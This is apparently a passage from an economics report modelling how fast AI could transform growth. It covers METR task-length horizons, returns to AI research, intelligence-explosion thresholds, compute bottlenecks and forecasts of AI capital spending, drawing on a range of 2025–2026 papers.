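Low elasticities of substitution in today's data are weak evidence that human labour will limit growth for ever. An economist in 1700 who measured how easily other inputs replaced land would have found that they barely did, and might have predicted that land would always limit growth. That limit rose because coal replaced land in some of its uses, much as machines replace people in some tasks in a task model.

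But the precedent was also slow. Towns and early industry grew for two centuries while land still limited their growth, and the acceleration that followed took decades. Dependence on labour may be harder to escape than dependence on land, because labour has far more uses, and its share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. A more useful measure would be the share of AI's own costs that goes to workers, from chip design and factories to power stations, but nobody seems to have estimated it carefully. As long as that share is high, AI labour cannot multiply independently of people.

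### How long a task AI can finish

Researchers regularly measure one source of complementarity, the length of the tasks AI can complete, which Christiano calls horizon length. Joining up the pieces of a long project takes effort, even when people do all the work. In the model in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), a firm lowers its wage costs by giving each worker a narrower set of tasks, but then has to coordinate more workers.

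METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

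*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results from a new set of tests with longer tasks. According to press coverage that Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Today, a year-long project would have to be split into about 50 week-long pieces. If the trend continues, in about 20 months a model could attempt the whole project in one piece, though it would still fail half the time.

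METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

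The kind of task raises a larger doubt. METR's original tests consist mostly of self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. The new tests include work that needs judgement, and the models did badly on it. When the models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard expected of an employee.

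Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap were constant, it would cause a delay of only about a year and a half, because five doublings at 3.6 months each give a factor of 32. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which means the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the one on benchmarks.

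### From task length to the share of work automated

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) tries to convert the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete into a pace of automation. He assumes that the fraction of an industry's tasks that take a person longer than some time T is proportional to 1/T, so half as many tasks take more than two hours as take more than one. So each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, the fraction left to people halves. If that length doubles every six months, AI goes from doing half of all tasks to 31 out of 32, or 97 percent, in two years. At the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take just over 14 months.

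Barak calls the 1/T assumption "very rough and not really justified", and its implications depend on whether it describes the number of tasks or the hours of work. Growth models depend on the share of work, and a long task contains more work than a short one. If the 1/T rule describes the number of tasks, and tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, each doubling of length contains the same number of working hours, about 6 percent of the total. As the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50 to 97 percent, its share of the hours rises only from 6 to 30 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the hours takes between 13 and 14 doublings, which is nearly seven years at six months per doubling and four years at 3.6 months. Barak's figure of two years is right only if the rule describes hours of work.

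The calculation also leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI, and it assumes that the software trend holds for other work. Barak points out that its result would break with the past, since Jones and Tonetti's accounting shows the automated share of tasks rising slowly and steadily for decades. Barak suggests, more cautiously, that AI might take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The task model then gives a very different path from either version of the 1/T rule. At σ = 0.5, with human labour growing by 3 percent a year, the ceiling on output would rise by about 25 percent a year. The economy would grow far faster than it ever has, but the tasks left to people would still limit its growth.

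## When R&D investment replaces the yearly doubling

So far, this report has assumed that AI doubles every year, whatever companies spend on research. Economists often make the same assumption about technology in general. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most simply assume a rate of technical progress, usually a constant one.

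If progress is R&D-driven instead, the yearly doubling may fade, continue or speed up, and the S-curve changes shape with it.

### How research input drives progress

The standard formula for R&D-driven progress goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips supplies. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

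The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research can be done in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

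The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency growth settles at r times that rate. For efficiency to keep doubling every year, research input must therefore double every year at r = 1, grow by 74 percent a year at r = 1.25, and grow by 138 percent a year at r = 0.8.

The whole economy has followed this pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, and that β was 3.1 if λ is 1. With these values, the formula gives technical progress of 1.4 percent a year. Research effort had to grow more than thirtyfold over those 85 years to keep progress steady.

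### Four paths from the same starting speed

Suppose AI efficiency is doubling every year (a continuous growth rate of 69 percent), the stock of chips stays constant, and λ is 1. Later efficiency growth then depends on research input and r.

If research input is fixed and r is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. The first doubling takes 1.4 years, the second 2.9 and the third 5.8.

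If AI systems do all the research, research input is proportional to their efficiency, A, because doubling A doubles the research workforce. At r = 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so efficiency keeps doubling every year. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about seven years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the one before.

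The table applies these paths to the baseline economy, where people and AI are perfect substitutes and AI labour starts at a thousandth of human labour. The table also includes two values of r close to 1.

| Research input | r | First three doublings (years) | Onset | Midpoint | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.4, 2.9, 5.8 | never | never | – |
| Proportional to A | 0.8 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | year 15.2 | year 36.8 | never complete |
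| Proportional to A | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | year 9.6 | year 16.6 | 16.3 years |
| Proportional to A | 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | year 7.1 | year 10.4 | 6.6 years |
| Proportional to A | 1.1 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 | year 5.7 | year 7.6 | 3.4 years |
| Proportional to A | 1.25 | 0.93, 0.81, 0.71 | year 4.5 | year 5.5 | 1.6 years |

The rapid transition is unchanged only when r = 1. It comes earlier and is sharper when r is above 1, and it comes later and takes longer when r is below 1. At r = 0.8 the transition never finishes, because AI labour eventually grows more slowly than human labour and AI's share peaks at 87 percent. With fixed research input, AI's share never reaches 1 percent, so there is no transition.

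Small differences in r matter more than large differences in complementarity. Lowering the elasticity of substitution between people and AI from infinity to 2 doubles the length of the transition. Lowering r from 1 to 0.9 makes the transition two and a half times as long, because the slowdown compounds over more than a dozen doublings.

At r = 1.25, output rises by only 26 percent in the four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, although the same initial AI growth rate never produces a one-year doubling in the baseline.

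In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord treats a result like the infinite efficiency in year seven as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before efficiency becomes infinite. One candidate is the time each round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Ord proves that efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time unless this time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time.

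Training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In the last row of the table, AI efficiency doubles about every three months by the midpoint of the transition. A fixed training time would therefore slow the second half of that transition more than the first, and the transition would still start early.

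### Estimates of r for AI software

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research input, measured by staff at the leading AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates, these are 92 and 86 percent, so r is 1.07.

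*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) instead measures research input by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three central estimates are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4.

The table compares these figures with estimates for other technologies. The economy-wide and chip figures come from Trammell and Korinek's review, and Tadepalli compiled the chess figure.

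| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | – |
| Whole economy, if the average researcher had not become less able | 0.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | – |

Software research thus seems to give much better returns than research in general, but most of the ranges for r include 1. Tadepalli's simulations put r above 1 in 56 percent of cases. Their largest source of uncertainty is the growth rate of efficiency, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

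The measures of research input are no better. Language models draw heavily on ideas from computer vision and from universities, which a count of papers on language leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think research input probably grew more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, counting university research would lower the measured growth of total input and raise the estimate of r.

A bigger problem is that nearly all the data come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Chan and colleagues point out that some improvements, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale. Attributing the whole gain to researchers makes the estimate of r too high for a world in which computing power has stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them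 would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried counting computing power as a research input, as well as researchers. After ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's annual spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, which puts r at roughly 0.96. But that figure assumes computing and researchers grow together. If AI researchers multiply while the computing available for experiments stays constant, only the input with a third of the weight grows. The feedback loop's r then falls to a third of its value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The result therefore depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce computing, which is a matter of complementarity within research.

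Chan and colleagues calculate what their preferred values would imply if AI did all the research and no such bottleneck appeared. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula reaches infinity less than two months later.

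That example relies on λ as well as r. Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the gap between λ and β. With the same r but a λ of 1, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, so researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Economists usually assume the opposite, and Tadepalli's model rules out values above 1.

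Better chips also add to AI labour, and their r of about 5 is far above 1. That figure counts only research in the chip industry and leaves out ideas from other industries. New chips also have to be made in factories that take years to build, whereas companies can install better software at once. Chips could therefore sustain a feedback loop that software alone could not, though probably at a slower pace.

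### Research that gets a fixed share of GDP

In the cases above, research input either never grew or grew in step with AI efficiency. But companies have to pay for chips and staff out of revenue or investment, and the amount available depends on the size of the economy.

Suppose the economy always spends one constant share of GDP on AI research and another on running AI systems. Efficiency initially doubles every year, AI starts with 0.1 percent of output, and human output grows by 3 percent a year. While AI is too small to affect GDP, research input also grows by only about 3 percent a year, so the yearly doubling can't continue. With λ and r both at 1, efficiency growth slows from 69 percent a year to about 10 percent after ten years, and would keep falling towards 3 percent.

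AI eventually reverses the slowdown. As AI starts to raise GDP, spending on research and chips grows, which raises GDP further. AI output is efficiency (A) times spending, and spending is a constant share of output, so AI's share of output is proportional to efficiency. The onset comes when efficiency is 100 times its starting level, the midpoint at 500 times, and the 90 percent mark at 900 times.

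| r | Progress after 10 years | Onset | Midpoint | 90 percent mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% a year | year 55 | year 96 | year 105 |
| 1.25 | 13% a year | year 37 | year 66 | year 72 |
| 2 | 19% a year | year 19 | year 31 | year 34 |

The onset comes decades later than in the baseline, where progress is exogenous and the onset is in year 7. At r = 2, AI's share takes 12 years to rise from 10 to 50 percent but only 2.6 years to rise from 50 to 90 percent, compared with 3.3 years for each in the baseline. The rise from 50 to 90 percent is faster than in the baseline only when r is well above 1, and at r = 1 it takes nine years.

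The calculation assumes that the economy can spend output on AI as soon as it is produced, so the final rise is steeper than real construction times would allow. It also assumes that AI can replace people in producing everything.

Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if AI automates research but people remain essential to production. Output then grows only as fast as technology and population together. If r is above 1, growth still explodes. If r is a third, as in the economy-wide estimate, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. This increase would hardly be noticeable, though progress could be fast for a while as research expanded.

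*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how large such a temporary burst could be. It uses economy-wide values that put r at about 0.31, far too low for a self-sustaining explosion. But if the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade, technology still improves about 50-fold, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. With a low r, fast progress takes a lot of research input, but it is possible as long as that input can keep growing.

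### The old feedback loop

Davidson argues that a loop between output and research drove growth for most of history. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the data Davidson uses, world output growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person at the technological frontier has since stayed near 2 percent a year. If AI can replace people in both production and research, more output can again lead to more workers and researchers. Davidson concludes that this could plausibly push world growth above 30 percent a year before 2100.

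The historical argument supports the direction of the effect better than its timing. A curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BC reaches infinity in 2047, but the early figures are rough guesses and the curve has fitted the past century badly. Economists in a survey that Davidson cites all thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. The survey included a reminder of twentieth-century growth and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about whether this loop could return.

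The same theory implies that without AI researchers, growth should slow. The number of researchers has risen exponentially for about 80 years just to keep growth constant, and slower population growth will make that rise harder to sustain. Davidson therefore finds stagnation as plausible as explosive growth, whereas a model with exogenous progress allows for neither.

### When AI spending levels off

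AI's recent progress has come with the kind of surge in research input that a yearly doubling requires, but the surge is unlikely to last at its present pace. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast that capital spending by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will rise by 106 percent in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly 1 percent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would exceed total world output in less than seven years.

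Banks expect the slowdown much sooner. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports several forecasts: JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then to be nearly flat by early 2028, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by 12 percent in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read) reports a UBS forecast of 25 percent growth in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. The 2027 forecasts differ widely, but all the 2028 forecasts are far below the growth rates of recent years.

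If r is 1 and research input grows as fast as spending, growth of 106 percent a year supports a doubling of AI efficiency roughly every year. Growth of 60 percent supports a doubling every year and a half, and growth of 12 percent a doubling every six years. Progress would slow gradually even if input growth dropped straight to 12 percent, with the next three doublings taking about 1.3, 2.2 and 3.2 years.

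However, capital spending is only a rough guide to research input. It adds to a stock of chips, which keeps growing after spending levels off. If spending has doubled every year and then stays constant, the stock still grows by 50 percent in the first year of constant spending, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Newer chips also do more computing per dollar. But some of the extra money goes to higher equipment prices. TrendForce attributes part of the rise in 2027 to higher component costs, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

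Companies also divide their chips between research and serving customers, and could shift more of them to research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. The world has about that many human researchers now, so even a modest share of existing computing would then add greatly to the research workforce.

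Rising revenue might also sustain spending growth for longer than the banks expect. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that computing power at leading AI companies grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. As long as revenue grows faster than computing power, each round of chips can help pay for a larger one. Unlike the software loop, this loop requires customers, so it depends on AI becoming useful in the wider economy.

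If spending levels off in 2028, AI will perhaps have gone through two more yearly doublings by then. An AI share of 0.1 percent today would have grown to about 0.4 percent, well short of the onset. Extrapolating the yearly doubling would put the onset about five years later. R&D-driven progress would meet that forecast only if AI researchers, cheaper chips or higher revenue replaced the growth that investors have been funding.

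A slowdown in R&D spending would also be informative. While spending doubles every year, AI efficiency would double yearly whether progress is exogenous or driven by R&D with r = 1, so past data can't be used to distinguish the two. If spending flattened and efficiency still doubled every year, that would be strong evidence that research had become largely automated, with r at least about 1. If efficiency took longer to double as spending slowed, the simple extrapolation would be wrong.

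### Learning by doing

In a variant of Hanson's model, technology improves through production experience instead of research. General technology rises with the economy's cumulative output raised to the power φ (phi) = 0.23. The price of computers falls with the total number ever made, raised to the power ψ (psi) = 0.89.

For computers, ψ plays the part of r, with production as the input. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 46 percent. Since cheaper computers also mean that the same money buys more of them, which adds to experience, prices fall about eight times as fast as the economy grows. The growth rate becomes

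growth = (labour's share × population growth) / D

D = 1 − capital's share − φ − (computers' share)/(1 − ψ)

"Share" here means the exponent on each input in Hanson's production function. With the exponents and population growth of Hanson's main model, D starts at 0.088 and the economy doubles every 16 years, as before.

Suppose machines take over a small part of what people do, so that labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and computers' share rises by the same amount. The doubling time then falls from 16 years to 14 with exogenous progress, but to 13 months with learning by doing. (Because Hanson rounds φ and ψ, the formula as printed gives closer to 15 months.) Learning by doing shortens it this much because D drops to about 0.006. Dividing by 1 − ψ multiplies every change in computers' share by nine, so a shift of 0.009 removes almost all of D. If labour's share falls to 0.24, D is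 negative, no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates without limit.

At that point machines have taken over only 4 percent of labour's former role. The growth explosion therefore begins before the onset, which requires a share of 10 percent. With exogenous progress, the growth rate and AI's share rise together, but when progress depends on output, growth can take off while people still do almost all the work.

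The 13-month figure depends on Hanson's choice of φ and ψ, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Hanson chose values that reproduce past growth, assuming that experience explains all technical progress, and these values leave D close to zero from the start. If ψ were 0.5, because research and other causes account for part of the fall in prices, a change in computers' share would count only twice instead of nine times. Hanson uses the exogenous version for the main results because the learning version is so much more explosive.

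Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems have advanced quickly by learning from the internet, and that further large gains may require data on what people learn from experience at work. If research needs such data and nothing else can replace them, the supply of data limits progress, and that supply grows with economic activity regardless of the number of AI researchers. AI would then more closely follow the path with a fixed share of GDP, where progress is slow until AI has begun to enlarge the economy.

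## When research needs both people and AIs

The fastest transitions described so far assume that AI systems do all AI research. Today, AI companies also need people for the tasks AI cannot do and computing power for experiments. If these inputs are gross complements, each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before, because the inputs that have not grown limit its pace.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the feedback as a chain with three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips if

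(capability gained from better algorithms) × (research effort gained from capability) × r > 1

Each gain is the percentage change in one step that follows from a 1 percent change in the step before, and r is the returns to research. Complementarity between human and AI labour reduces the middle term.

### Feedback across the economy

AI can also do research outside AI companies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the technological feedback loop, better software gets more work out of the same chips, including work on chip design, and better chips run more AI systems that can improve software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together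 outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The table gives a simplified calculation of how the loops add up when AI labour doubles and tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, as Davidson and colleagues assume in their main result. It shows how much further AI labour then grows, in doublings, because of the tasks AI does in each part of the economy.

| Where AI does tasks | AI's share of tasks | Returns to research (r) | Further doublings of AI labour |
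|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research | h | 5 | 5h |
| Software research | s | 1 | s |
| All other research | t | 1/3 | 0.5t |
| Ordinary production | y | – | y |

If AI does a tenth of the tasks in chip research, for example, doubling AI labour raises the input to that research by a tenth of a doubling. With r at 5, chip efficiency rises by half a doubling, and AI labour grows with it. The last two rows cover feedback through output, which pays for more chips. They assume that ordinary capital earns a third of income and grows along with output.

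Growth is explosive if 5h + s + 0.5t + y is more than 1, because each doubling of AI labour then leads to more than one further doubling. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share must be more than 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

In a later column, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report the same 13 percent from their own calibration. There, automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, compared with five times in the table. (One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, has since joined the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company.)

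Growth rises steeply just before the threshold. In the simplified version, long-run growth is twice as fast when AI does 7 percent of tasks everywhere and five times as fast when it does 11 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling at 8 percent.

Crossing the threshold doesn't determine how soon growth takes off. Davidson and colleagues note that just above it, output may take many decades to become infinite. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, which makes the sum in the table about 1.3, and output becomes infinite within six years.

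All these figures depend on σ being 1. If σ is lower, AI's contribution shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks, σ is 0.61, and AI labour equals human labour. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort by half a doubling. Once AI labour is a hundred times human labour, the next doubling raises research effort by only a twentieth of a doubling. The thresholds of 8 and 13 percent therefore apply to an economy without bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues themselves consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI.

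### How fast automation must advance

Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth survives bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli works out how fast that is for AI research alone, with the number of researchers and chips fixed. However abundant AI labour becomes, research effort cannot exceed

human researchers × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling from the task model, applied to research. For progress to keep accelerating, the ceiling must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. The share of tasks left to people must therefore fall by more than 1 − 2^(−(1 − σ)) with each doubling of effort. This threshold is 50 percent when σ is 0, 29 percent when it is 0.5 and 7 percent when it is 0.9. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is 24 percent.

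AI must also become more efficient. If it could do more and more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover all of them, and the total amount of AI labour would not grow. Efficiency must therefore more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles, which is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1. The slower of the two processes limits the overall pace, however fast the other is.

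To estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks. The fitted distribution implies that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. Better algorithms account for 46 percent of the horizon's growth and larger training runs for the rest, so only the algorithms' share counts when the number of chips is fixed. On these figures, the share of tasks left to people falls by about 60 percent with each doubling of research effort, well above the 24 percent required.

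In Tadepalli's simulations, automation is fast enough in 85 percent of cases, and the automation and efficiency conditions both hold in 49 percent. Only efficiency falls short in 37 percent, and only automation in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw from wide ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

The automation estimate is also less certain than it looks. METR chose its test tasks to measure AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks. Naam's comparison also suggests that horizons may grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. But the margin for error is wide. The estimate uses a doubling time of about four months, and at Tadepalli's central values, automation would be too slow only if the horizon took 15 months or more to double.

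Averages over all research tasks can hide a bottleneck in one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use. If each uses half and AI can improve only one of them, the total can never fall by more than half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the compute needed to run a trained model, and less in designing new architectures.

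Faster AI research might not bring the economic transition forward much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could improve faster while a lack of data from ordinary work holds back the broad ones.

### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine the case where AI can do everything human researchers do but the stock of chips is fixed.

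If σ is above 1, progress explodes when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it explodes only if r multiplied by labour's share of research input is above 1. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort, and progress can explode only if ideas become easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. The method compares the price of labour relative to computing with the quantities the companies used:

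log(research computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing)

The price of computing fell steeply compared with wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, σ is high. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the estimate is 2.58, so computing and labour are gross substitutes.

But a given amount of computing power allows fewer useful experiments as AI models grow, because researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale. Whitfill and Wu also ran a version that counts near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean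 that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

Sampling error can't explain the conflict between the two estimates. Even with standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which allow for errors in the data, one 95 percent range lies wholly above 1 and the other wholly below. The result depends on what one counts as the input. Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both versions. The data suit the first version better, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result.

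The second estimate has a particular weakness because the same figures for training computing appear on both sides of its equation. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices after accounting for the size of training runs.

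The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 percent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

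The table gives a further reason to doubt that σ is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table's figures come from the CES function, with that third as labour's share and computing power held constant.

| σ between research labour and computing | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
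|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.9 | 3.6 times | 38 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 20 times | no limit |

At σ = 0.1, an unlimited number of researchers, however brilliant, would speed up research by 5 percent. That is hard to believe, because much better researchers would drop bad ideas before testing them, catch bugs before an expensive run, and learn more from each result and from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for how well researchers can predict full-scale results from small tests, but holds it constant. If AI researchers are better than people at such predictions, the same chips support more useful experiments, which raises the limit on the speedup.

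The objection makes values of σ near zero implausible over large increases in research labour, but it doesn't show that σ is 1 or more. Researchers can judge some ideas only by testing them at full scale, and no amount of thought lets them finish a training run immediately. The first hundredfold increase in research labour has a similar effect whether σ is 0.8 or 1, and the difference becomes large only after that. Forecasting when research first speeds up therefore requires a less precise value of σ than forecasting how much it eventually speeds up.

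### Better machines or more automated tasks

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, offers a model for any field of research, from cancer drugs to software, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks complement each other. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

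In the model, a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by a percentage equal to machines' share of spending. In American research that share is at most about a third, since people account for about two-thirds of the cost. Each further improvement adds less. The table gives Jones's results for σ = 0.5, with machines starting at a third of spending.

| Change | Research becomes faster by a factor of |
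|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at half of the tasks they do now | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all of the tasks they do now | 2.25 |
| Machines go from half of all tasks to all of them, but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

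Research speeds up substantially only if machines both take over more tasks and become more productive at them. However good the machines are, they must take over about half of the tasks people do now to make research ten times as fast. If they take over 60 percent, they must also become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent about 10 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones concludes that such AIs cannot speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks require work outside the datacentre.

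The choice of σ = 0.5 has some support. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated the elasticity in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, that study measured how well people on a team can make up for one another, and Jones has to assume that the same figure applies between people and machines. A second argument is that computers already do arithmetic many orders of magnitude faster than people, but economics research, which relies on a lot of arithmetic, has not sped up to match.

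Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. AI research lies in between, since its experiments run on computers but still take time and chips.

### A forecast with no substitution between tasks

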